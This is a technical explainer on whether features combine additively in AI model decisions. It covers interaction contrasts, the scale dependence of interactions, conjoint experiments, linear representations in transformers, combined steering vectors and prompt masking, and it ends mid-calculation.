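# Do features combine additively in model decisions, and what follows for testing

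## What it means for attributes to combine additively

An AI model's decision usually depends on several things. A loan-screening model may use the applicant's income, job and debts, and perhaps a first name that hints at gender. A software agent may use its goal, its tools and the contents of the files it opens. The decision is additive if each of these things shifts the outcome by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. It is not additive if the size of one shift depends on something else in the input. For example, a high income might help a lot, but only for applicants with a permanent job.

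The distinction matters mostly because tests cost money and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. If a decision is additive, a tester can change one attribute at a time, record each shift, and add the shifts to predict cases that nobody has run. Otherwise the sum can be wrong, sometimes by enough to miss a failure. Psychologists and political scientists faced the same problem decades ago when they studied how people make judgments, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

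### Main effects and interactions

An *attribute* is a property of the input that a tester can vary, and its *levels* are the values it can take. A *combination* is one choice of level for every attribute, so each combination is a possible test case. For example, if the inputs to a loan model vary in two binary attributes, income (0 for low, 1 for high) and job (0 for temporary, 1 for permanent), there are four combinations. f(10) is the probability that the model approves an applicant with a high income and a temporary job, and f(00), f(01) and f(11) are defined in the same way.

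Suppose tests give f(00) = 0.20, f(10) = 0.50 and f(01) = 0.35. Starting from the weakest applicant, a high income adds 0.30 and a permanent job adds 0.15. An additive rule would then approve the strongest applicant with probability 0.65. Suppose the fourth test gives 0.90 instead. The difference is the *interaction contrast*:

f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00) = 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.25

The contrast is also a difference between two differences. High income adds 0.55 for someone with a permanent job and 0.30 for someone with a temporary one, and 0.55 − 0.30 is again 0.25. Swapping the roles of income and job gives the same number. If the contrast is zero, the two attributes combine additively.

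The *main effect* of an attribute is the average change in the output when that attribute changes, taken over the levels of the others. For income it is the average of 0.30 and 0.55, or 0.425. For the job it is 0.275. A main effect exists whether or not there is an interaction, but when there is one, the average may not match the change for any individual. No applicant in this example gains 0.425 from a high income.

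The same bookkeeping works for any number of attributes. Any function f of n attributes splits into

f(x) = c + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + g₁₂…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here c is the average output over all combinations. Each gᵢ is the average output at one level of attribute i, minus c. Each pairwise term gᵢⱼ is the average output at one pair of levels, minus c and minus the two single-attribute terms, and so on, up to a last term that involves every attribute. The *order* of a term is the number of attributes in it. A third-order term appears when a pairwise contrast changes with a third attribute, for instance if income and job reinforce each other for applicants under 30 but not for older ones. The split assumes nothing about f, and its terms add up to exactly f (for binary attributes, it is known as a Fourier expansion). An *additive model* keeps only the constant and the single-attribute terms.

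If every combination gets equal weight, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. The share of variance at order k is the total variance of the order-k terms divided by the variance of f. In the loan example, the first-order terms account for 94% of the variance, and an additive approximation loses the 6% that comes from the interaction.

The additive model does well on average. The best additive fit to all four cases misses each by about 0.06. But a tester who ran only the first three cases and added up the shifts would miss the fourth by 0.25. A high first-order share therefore does not guarantee an accurate prediction for a particular untested case.

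The shares can also be a misleading guide to familiar rules. If a model approves only applicants with both a high income and a permanent job (a logical AND), two thirds of the variance is first-order, although few people would call that rule additive. If the model instead approves applicants who have exactly one of the two, both main effects are zero, so the first-order share is zero as well, and a tester who looks only at averages will conclude that neither attribute matters. If a rule requires ten binary attributes, the first-order share falls to about 1%, and most of the variance is in terms that involve four, five or six attributes.

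### How many unknowns there are

Ten binary attributes make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An additive model has only 11 parameters, one constant and one number for each attribute. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs brings the count to 56, and adding the 120 triples brings it to 176. A model with interactions of every order has 1,024 parameters, so it is no simpler than a list of the output for each combination.

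A tester needs at least as many distinct cases as there are parameters, and more runs if the output is noisy. Additivity therefore reduces the number of cases needed by a factor of roughly a hundred here, and the reduction grows quickly with the number of attributes. With pairwise terms, the reduction is smaller but still large.

The number of possible combinations grows faster when attributes have more than two levels. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, describe an experiment in which 311 people chose between imaginary candidates for US president. Each candidate had eight attributes. Six of them, such as religion, profession and age, had six levels each, and the other two, gender and military service, had two, which gives 186,624 possible candidates. Each respondent saw six pairs, so the experiment covered at most 3,732 candidates, or 2% of the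 total. An additive model of the choices needs 33 parameters, which a sample of this size can easily support. Including every pairwise term raises the number to 469, which would be hard to estimate from this sample, and estimating a separate value for every possible candidate would be impossible.

The designers of such experiments do not get to choose whether the higher terms exist. They only choose whether to estimate them.

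### The answer depends on the scale

There is a catch in the definition. Whether two attributes interact depends on the units of the output.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the everyday example of a driver who has 100 km to cover. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The benefit of speeding up can be correctly described in terms of either speed or travel time. In speed, the gain is 10 km/h in both cases, so there is no interaction. In travel time, the gain depends on the starting speed, which is an interaction.

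For AI decisions, the two scales most often considered are probability and *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a constant. Logistic regression, a common basis for credit scorecards, adds up contributions in log-odds and then converts the sum into a probability.

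Suppose a loan model is exactly additive in log-odds. An applicant with neither a high income nor a permanent job has log-odds of −4, and each of these attributes adds 2. The four possible log-odds are −4, −2, −2 and 0, with no interaction by construction. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5. Their contrast is 0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28, which is a sizeable interaction on the probability scale.

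A tester who has run three of the cases and wants to predict the fourth has to choose a scale on which to add the shifts. Language models commonly report log-probabilities, so the plain logarithm of the probability is a third candidate.

| Scale on which the shifts add | Predicted probability for the fourth case | Interaction contrast once the true value (0.5) is in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.22 | +0.28 |
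| Log-probability | 0.79 | −0.46 |
| Log-odds | 0.50 | 0 |

So the same three measurements lead to predictions of 0.22, 0.50 or 0.79 depending on the scale, and even the sign of the interaction changes. A claim that attributes interact is therefore incomplete without a stated scale.

How much probability and log-odds disagree depends on where the probabilities fall. If the same rule starts at −2 instead of −4, the probabilities become 0.119, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.881, and their contrast is zero. The curve that links the two scales is nearly straight in the middle of the range and bends symmetrically around 0.5, but at each end, near 0 and near 1, it bends sharply in one direction. Failures of a deployed model are usually rare, so the probabilities that a safety tester cares about tend to be near 0, where the choice of scale matters most.

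Turning a probability into a yes or no bends the scale further still. If the bank approves everyone whose probability is at least 0.5, the four outcomes of the additive rule become 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is a logical AND with a contrast of +1. Put the cut-off at 0.1 and the outcomes become 0, 1, 1 and 1, a logical OR with a contrast of −1. The scoring rule inside has not changed at all. An observer who sees only the decisions might describe the first bank as demanding both qualifications and the second as accepting either, and both descriptions would be accurate accounts of the decisions and poor accounts of the score. (Rounding answers to the points of a questionnaire does a milder version of the same thing.)

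### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Because a change of units can create or remove an interaction, it is useful to know which interactions survive every reasonable change of units. Duncan Luce and John Tukey laid the foundation for this in 1964 with the theory of *conjoint measurement*, which requires only a ranking of combinations of two or more attributes by their outcomes. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer describe the underlying question as whether any increasing transformation of the outcome makes the interaction disappear.

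If two binary attributes each always raise the outcome, by whatever amount, a change of scale can always remove an interaction between them, however large it looks. The outcome is lowest for 00 and highest for 11, with the other two in between. We can relabel the lowest outcome 0, the middle two 1 and 2, and the highest 3. This preserves their order and makes the contrast 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the middle two are equal, the labels 0, 1, 1 and 2 also give a contrast of 0. The loan model with probabilities of 0.20, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.90 is an example.

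Now suppose a high income raises the chance of approval for people with a temporary job but lowers it for people with a permanent one. An increasing transformation preserves the order of the values, so a high income still raises the result for one group and lowers it for the other. An additive rule can't do this because it gives income the same fixed shift for both groups, so no such transformation can remove the interaction. Geoff Loftus made this point to psychologists in 1978, and Wagenmakers and colleagues call the two kinds of interaction removable and nonremovable.

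A cut-off can give applicants with different scores the same decision, but it never reverses their order. An additive score with a cut-off can therefore act like an AND or an OR, but it can never produce a rule that approves only applicants with exactly one of two qualifications. If a tester finds a genuine reversal in the final yes-or-no decisions, where the same change gets one applicant approved and another rejected, no additive score on any scale could have produced those decisions.

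The AND falls between the two kinds. Its outcomes are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so income has no effect in one row and a full effect in the other. Strictly speaking, no increasing transformation can make it additive, because equal outcomes stay equal. But this depends on exact equality, which is very hard to establish from data, so Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable". Conditions that are too hard or too easy push all outcomes towards the minimum or maximum, where small differences are hard to see. Under the additive loan rule, for example, the weakest applicant has an approval probability of 0.018, so a tester who samples that case 50 times has a 40% chance of seeing no approvals. If the bank applies a cut-off at 0.5, the tester will see none even in a million runs, and can detect the difference between 0.018 and 0.119 only by looking at the score.

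Researchers have not been careful about this. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed all 88 articles in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 significant two-by-two interactions. They classed only four as nonremovable, and most of the rest were borderline. Of the 100 people they surveyed, mostly psychology students and professors, only four correctly identified a removable interaction.

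Removable interactions are real and can matter. The psychologists object to inferring a hidden process, such as memory strength, from a visible score, such as the share of words recalled. The same concern applies to studying how a loan model arrives at its decisions, but not to predicting how many applicants will get a loan. The number of approvals depends on probabilities, so an interaction of 0.28 in probability affects whether people get loans, even if taking logarithms would remove it.

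When attributes have more than two levels, a constant direction is not enough to establish additivity. Suppose two attributes have three levels each, and let a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃ be the levels' contributions under an additive rule. If a₁ + b₂ is at least a₂ + b₁, and a₂ + b₃ is at least a₃ + b₂, then adding the inequalities and cancelling the shared terms shows that a₁ + b₃ is at least a₃ + b₁. This condition, called *double cancellation*, involves only the order of the outcomes, so a tester can check it without knowing the right scale. A violation rules out additivity on every scale. Passing is weaker evidence because, as Perline and colleagues point out, some tables satisfy both double cancellation and constant direction but still cannot be rescaled to be additive.

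Perline and colleagues also tried the idea on real data, using nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people on parole, such as whether they had finished school or had a history of drug use. They grouped the people by total score and analysed the table twice. One computer program searched for the increasing transformation that made the table most nearly additive. The other assumed additivity in log-odds, which is the Rasch model, a standard model for scoring mental tests. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.997 for the score groups and 0.985 for the nine items, so log-odds was very close to the best scale available. Additivity requires each item's contribution to stay the same across score groups, but six of the nine items failed this check even though the overall fit was good.

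### Averages over everything else

Many experiments with a lot of attributes make no attempt to map interactions, and report an average for each attribute instead. In a *conjoint experiment*, respondents choose between profiles, or rate them, while the researcher sets the attributes of each profile at random. The usual summary is the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced. They explain it as a hypothetical calculation. Take a rich candidate and an otherwise identical poor one, put each against the same opponent, and note the difference in the probability of winning. Repeat this for every other set of attributes that the candidate and the opponent might have, and take the weighted average of the differences. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, write it compactly. For a change in attribute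 j from level ℓ₀ to level ℓ,

AMCE = E[Y(ℓ, A₋ⱼ) − Y(ℓ₀, A₋ⱼ)]

where Y is the probability that respondents choose the profile and the average E runs over the distribution of all the other attributes, A₋ⱼ. If every combination is equally likely, this is just the main effect.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two AI hiring systems they would rather face. Letting a human make the final decision after the AI makes suggestions raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.287, compared with letting the AI decide alone. A right to human review after a rejection raised it by 0.156, and an independent bias audit by 0.068.

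A table of AMCEs cannot show whether preferences are additive, even though it lists one number per level, as an additive model does. Researchers usually estimate AMCEs with a regression that has no interaction terms. Molitor and colleagues note that this regression estimates the averages correctly even if preferences are not additive, because random assignment of the attributes is enough.

Averages can also hide large opposing effects. Suppose a hiring model raises the chances of applicants over 50 by 0.20 for senior posts and lowers them by 0.20 for junior posts. If half the posts tested are senior and half are junior, the AMCE of age is zero. If 80% are senior, it is +0.12, and if 80% are junior, it is −0.12. The model is the same in all three tests and uses age in each of them.

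Ono and Burden showed 1,583 American voters pairs of imaginary candidates, each with 13 attributes whose values were drawn with equal probability. For candidates for Congress, being a woman changed the probability of winning by −0.09 percentage points, which is almost no effect. But drawing values with equal probability made many candidates unrealistic. Two thirds of the Republicans in the experiment were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with only three of 296 actual Republican legislators. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reweighted the profiles to resemble the real Congress, one party at a time. Women then had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. The choice of weights matters only because gender interacts with the other attributes. If effects were additive, every weighting would give the same average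 marginal component effect (AMCE).

In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) used the same data to test whether an attribute matters in any way, not only on average. They checked whether a flexible machine-learning model finds a stronger link between the attribute and the choices than it would if the attribute were a random label. By this test, gender did matter for congressional candidates. They warn that a narrow confidence interval around zero shows only that the average effect is weak.

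Averages also combine how often an effect occurs with how big it is. If an attribute raises a score by 0.05 in eight cases out of ten and lowers it by 0.60 in the other two, its average effect is −0.08, although it helps most of the time. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that, for a similar reason, an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from what most voters prefer.

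Researchers can still test for interactions. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether job seekers value a right to human review more when the hiring system makes more mistakes. Failing to find an interaction would have proved little, since a small or noisy study can miss one that exists. So before looking at the data, they decided to call an interaction negligible if its whole 90% confidence interval lay within a limit of 0.05 in choice probability. The interval for human review met that limit and would also have met a limit of 0.03. The interval for having a human make the final decision extended past 0.05, so the experiment does not rule out a larger interaction between that attribute and the error rate. They stated that they were measuring interactions in probability, and they repeated the main analysis in log-odds as a check.

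## Why linear features inside a network do not guarantee additive outputs

Researchers who study people can observe only their choices, but with a neural network they can also inspect the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. There is good evidence that these numbers often have an additive structure. The network's decisions may still not be additive, because it can store information as a sum and then use it non-additively. Additive structure inside the network therefore does not guarantee that a few tests are enough.

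### The linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands. These numbers, called *activations*, form a vector, which has a direction and a length. A *feature* is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as whether the text is in French. An attribute, by contrast, is something a tester sets in the input, such as an applicant's income, and the network may or may not have a feature for it.

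The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features as directions. An activation vector h is then a sum of feature vectors:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

The vector aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the number zᵢ is the feature's strength in the current input. If a loan model has one direction for a high income and another for a permanent job, its representation of an applicant with both is the sum of those two vectors and the vectors for everything else the model represents.

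The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used it by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the hypothesis among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction, while the weak form is that only some are.

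Neither form limits what can count as a feature. A network may give the combined property "has a high income and a permanent job" its own direction. The activation is still a sum, but one of its terms is then an interaction between two attributes.

### Storing, reading and using a feature

The formula above is a claim about how the network stores features. A second claim is that later layers can read each feature linearly, meaning that for every feature i there is a list of weights bᵢ such that the weighted sum bᵢ · h is close to zᵢ. Researchers check this by training a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to find such weights. A third claim is that features affect the decision additively, so that strengthening one shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount whatever the others are. Discussions of linear features often conflate these claims. A tester who wants to add up effects needs the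 third claim to hold, but most of the evidence concerns the first two.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that a feature can be stored along one direction and read along another. They use features for "cat" and "happy" as an illustration. Suppose there are only two neurons, with "cat" stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A happy text with no cats in it has the activation (0.6, 0.8), so measuring along the "cat" direction gives 0.6 when the right answer is 0. Reading with the weights (1, −0.75) correctly gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy".

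When a network has more features than neurons, some leakage between features is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues work out how many neurons a network needs to keep that leakage small. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are present in any one text. If the network can use any method to recover the features, about k log(m/k) neurons are enough. If it has to read each feature with a weighted sum, about k² log m neurons are enough, and it needs at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k). Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed when any method is allowed, and roughly quadruples it when the network has to use weighted sums.

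The square comes from adding up the leaks. For k leaks to total less than a tolerance ε, each has to be below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be around k²/ε², times a factor of log m to cover all m features. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues had proposed that networks exploit this, and called it *superposition*. The theorem shows that it is possible, but it is not a measurement of any real model.

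These leaks are additive because a weighted sum of a sum is another sum. A leak from "happy" therefore shifts the reading of "cat" by the same amount whatever else is in the text. Crowded storage makes readings inaccurate, but features interact only if there is a nonlinear step.

### Where a transformer computes interactions

Almost all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer starts with one vector for each token. Every layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total of the starting vector and the layer outputs is the *residual stream*. But each layer's output depends on the total so far, so the terms are not independent of each other.

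At the end, the model rescales the last vector and multiplies it by a table that holds one vector u for each possible next token. The results are scores called *logits*, and the probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If h is the rescaled vector, the comparison between "yes" and "no" is

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = h · (u_yes − u_no) = Σ zᵢ aᵢ · (u_yes − u_no)

If "yes" and "no" are the only allowed answers, the left side is the log-odds. Each feature adds its strength times a fixed number, so the decision is additive in the features at this last step. But dozens of layers have already computed these features, and some may represent combinations of attributes.

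Interactions can enter at several points, including attention, which moves information between tokens. The model gives each token a query, a key and a value, all of them linear functions of its vector. It multiplies the query of one token by the keys of the tokens before it, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the values. This would be linear if the weights were fixed, but they depend on the input. Attention therefore multiplies features of one token by features of another, and multiplies the result by what it copies. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), features that act like pointers, for example in copying tasks, had effects scattered across many possible outputs. We would expect this if the effect of a copying feature depends on what is being copied.

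Normalisation can also make outputs non-additive. Before most steps, the model divides the vector by a measure of its length. If one feature contributes 3 along its direction and nothing else is present, it contributes 1 after the division. If a second feature then adds 4 in a perpendicular direction, the length becomes 5 and the first feature's contribution drops to 0.6, even though its strength before the division is still 3.

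The remaining source is the *nonlinear layers* between the attention steps. The simplest nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Let a and b be two features that are each 0 or 1, stored linearly and perfectly readable. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) only has to add them, subtract 1 and apply ReLU:

| a | b | a + b − 1 | ReLU(a + b − 1) | a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) |
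|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron computes a logical AND, with an interaction contrast of +1. The layer adds the neuron's output to the residual stream along some direction, so "a AND b" is available to the next layer as a linear feature. Subtracting twice the AND from the plain sum gives "exactly one of the two", shown in the last column, and no change of scale can remove the interaction in that output. Every feature in this network is a direction, so the strong form of the hypothesis holds throughout, yet the output is as far from additive as it can be.

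A nonlinear function does not always produce an interaction. A ReLU produces one only when its inputs fall on both sides of zero, where the function bends. If the neuron computes ReLU(a + b + 1) instead, its input is always positive, its outputs are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the contrast is zero.

Real networks show interactions between layers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) tests GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task where the correct year must be later than one in the prompt. The measured output is the average logit of the later years minus that of the other years. Replacing one early nonlinear layer's output with its average over reference prompts lowered this difference by 0.374, and doing the same to only the next layer lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The second layer partly makes up for the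 loss of the first, so tests that disable one layer at a time understate the two layers' combined effect.

### Evidence for linear features, and the exceptions

There is plenty of evidence that many features are linear, and Lee and colleagues collect much of it. Researchers have used probes to find directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. Researchers also found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

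Whether a network appears to represent something linearly can depend on which features researchers look for. One team trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes for black and white discs were right 62–75% of the time, while linear probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. Training data seems to matter too. The relation between a country and its capital, which often appear together in text, is linear in some models, while the relation between a company and its chief executive is not.

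Other features are encoded as curved shapes or magnitudes rather than directions. Several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points a different way from the step from Thursday to Friday, and no single direction means "one day later". Some models place numbers on a spiral when they do two-digit addition. Researchers found that a GRU, an older kind of network, encoded a token's position in a sequence by the magnitude of its vectors.

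Adding one vector per item also loses the order of the items. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a network that stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 this way would represent 2, 7, 1 identically. A separate direction for every pairing of number and position would fix that, but whole sentences would need far too many directions. They propose that networks instead multiply the vector for each item by a vector for its position or role, then add the products. On sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", this formula accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models, and more than 90% in three models built to represent sentences. If this proposal is right, a representation is additive across roles, but the effect of a word depends on the role it fills.

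These exceptions refute the strong form, but the weak form is hard to refute because anyone can say that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about linearity should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. It should also state whether the network uses the feature or whether the feature is merely readable, since a probe can find information that does not affect the output. They also note that the mathematical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, a mismatch that remains unexplained.

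A feature with a curved representation can still have an additive effect on the output, so geometry alone does not show whether features interact in a decision. For example, a network could store weekdays in a circle and add a fixed amount to the log-odds for each day.

### Splitting a word's representation into shared and specific parts

The bookkeeping of main effects and interactions works for vectors as well as for single numbers, and Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, applied it to words that can be both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". They averaged each word's activations over its uses as a noun and again over its uses as a verb, then split each average into

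M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what both uses of "walk" share, and β is what all the verbs (or all the nouns) share. The interaction, γ, is whatever is specific to "walk" as a verb. If words and classes combined additively, γ would be zero.

They used 78 such words and six language models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the input layer, γ was close to zero. By the last layer, it accounted for 10–24% of the variation between these averages, more than the 4–8% for the shared class part. The word itself accounted for most of the rest. When they compared nouns as subjects with nouns as objects, γ was smaller, at 5–9%. These percentages exclude the much larger variation from one sentence to another. With that included, γ accounted for only 2–8% of the total.

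Even so, γ carries information. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared noun–verb direction and trained a probe on what was left to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was right 90–94% of the time in the largest model of each family, where guessing would give 50%. The shared direction therefore leaves out some of what the model represents about verbs.

To find out where the interaction comes from, they also trained small networks on artificial languages whose structure they controlled. In some of these languages, word and class contributed purely additively to the next-token logits. Networks with ReLU still formed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although it was tiny. Networks without a nonlinear function can't form one, because applying a linear function to a sum gives another sum. The widest networks reproduced their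 languages closely, so it seems a network can have an internal interaction while its outputs stay close to additive. An evaluator can't infer the size of an interaction in the outputs from the activations.

### Removing features and measuring the output

The most direct test of additivity is to change several features at once and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, did this with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed a subset of them, ran the rest of the model and recorded the output. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted an additive model to the outputs for 256 of these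 and used it to predict the outputs for the other 128.

The outputs were logits or differences between logits, such as the difference between a verb form that agrees with its subject and one that does not. Across three models and six tasks, the median share of variance that the additive model left unexplained ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%. Adding pairwise terms improved the ranking of untested subsets in all 18 settings, although the additive ranking was already very good, with an average correlation of 0.978.

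This strongly supports near-additivity on average, but individual predictions were less reliable. In two of the models, the additive fit mispredicted whether a removal would raise or lower the output for 5–13% of the untested subsets, depending on the task.

The small unexplained share is partly due to the choice of features. When Ma and colleagues described the same 16-dimensional space with randomly rotated directions, the share went up in every setting, in one case from 2% to 12%. The share also tended to be smaller at later layers. For a copying task in Mistral-7B, it fell from 18% at layer 8 to 2% at layer 24. A change made late passes through fewer nonlinear steps before it reaches the output, and the rotated directions showed the same trend. But in Llama-3.1 8B, the share for copying rose from 20% to 26%.

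### Adding steering vectors

*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations to change what the model does. Researchers often obtain this *steering vector* by averaging the activations for prompts that show some behaviour, such as politeness, and subtracting the average for prompts that do not. If the effects of steering vectors were additive, researchers could measure each vector's effect once and predict the effect of any combination.

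Ma and colleagues also tested this, using 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each with a fixed strength and its own layer. They ran 1,024 of the possible combinations on 1,400 multiple-choice exam questions, then fit a model of accuracy on half of the combinations and checked it on the other half.

| Model of the combined effect | Variance left unexplained | Rank correlation with the true order |
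|---|---|---|
| Additive | 64% | 0.59 |
| With pairwise terms | 39% | 0.78 |

So the average effect of every direction was not enough to predict most of the variation between combinations. Part of the remaining 39% is estimation error, because the pairwise model fits 137 coefficients to only 512 combinations.

These results contrast sharply with the removal experiment, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to steering alone. Accuracy depends only on which option scores highest, so it can show interactions even when the scores have none. Steering adds the directions at layers 12 to 30, so the earlier ones change the computation that the later ones feed into. A typical combination also contains about eight directions. Two vectors with modest strengths might have effects that are much closer to additive when measured in log-odds.

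Smaller studies of combined steering have had mixed results, and not all of the failures are interactions. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed, while injecting them at different places in the model worked better. One reason is that the vectors' directions can overlap. In *ORBIT* (2026), the directions for "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45. If both have length 1, adding "expert" cuts the push along the "concise" direction from 1 to 0.55. "Casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine of 0.46, so adding both overshoots to 1.46 along each direction. Both effects are ordinary addition, and a tester who had measured the effect of "expert" on conciseness would have predicted the weaker push.

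Combining steering vectors can also give weak results because of dilution, which is easy to mistake for interference. Two of the methods compared in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) average the vectors instead of summing them, so with four traits each vector is applied at a quarter of its strength. The result could then be weak even if every effect were additive.

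Side effects of this kind are common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Many were lopsided. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict this asymmetry, and the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A tester therefore has to measure the separate effects and can't calculate them from the angles. The experiment never combined two vectors, so it doesn't show that their effects fail to add up.

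The response to a single vector also limits how far effects can add. Ong and colleagues found it close to linear over the range where the text stayed coherent. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as the vector gets stronger, roughly straight for small strengths and flat at the ends. If each unit of strength shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, the probability follows the same kind of curve. Two vectors whose combined effect on probability is smaller than the sum of their separate effects may therefore still add in log-odds.

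Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, extracted a direction for characters who score high on two personality traits together, then tried to rebuild it from the directions for each trait. The two single-trait directions did better than unrelated pairs but left a substantial remainder. The researchers did not compare the rebuilt direction with the original in use, so whether the remainder affects behaviour is still open.

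### What a tester can assume

Linear features do justify adding the effects of small changes around a particular input. If the output is a smooth function of the activations, halving two changes roughly halves their separate effects and cuts their interaction to about a quarter. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine settings.

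Changing an attribute is usually not small in this sense. Replacing "temporary" with "permanent" in a loan application alters the activations at that token, and attention then carries the difference to every later token that attends to it. A sum that is accurate near one applicant's activations may be wrong for another applicant, whose activations may lie in a region where the network's nonlinearities respond differently.

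A tester who knows that a model stores income and employment as clean directions therefore has a good reason to try an additive model first, and can monitor both features with probes. But knowing this does not limit how wrong the additive prediction can be for an untested applicant. To set such a limit, the tester has to run some combinations of income and employment and compare the model's outputs with the additive predictions.

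## Measuring interactions by masking parts of a prompt

Masking parts of a single prompt can produce thousands of combinations of attributes faster than writing them out by hand. A researcher splits the prompt into parts (words, sentences or whole documents), replaces some of them with a placeholder token, and records a number from the model's output, such as the log-odds of an answer. Each choice of parts to replace is a *mask*. Every part is a binary attribute, either present or masked, so a prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ possible masks. The method doesn't require access to the model's activations.

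### The output as a sum over subsets

Let S be the set of parts that stay in the prompt, and f(S) the recorded output. The Fourier expansion is

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of the parts, and |S∩T| is the number of parts of T that stay. Each subset has one coefficient, F(T), which enters with a plus sign if an even number of its parts stay and with a minus sign otherwise. The same signs turn outputs back into coefficients:

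F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the need for interactions with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a sentiment model gives positive scores to favourable reviews, and we mask only "never" and "fails". With invented scores, the four cases might be:

| Sentence | Words that stay | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Her acting ___ ___ to impress | neither | 1 |
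| Her acting never ___ to impress | "never" | −1 |
| Her acting ___ fails to impress | "fails" | −2 |
| Her acting never fails to impress | both | 4 |

The coefficients are

F(∅) = (1 − 1 − 2 + 4)/4 = 0.5
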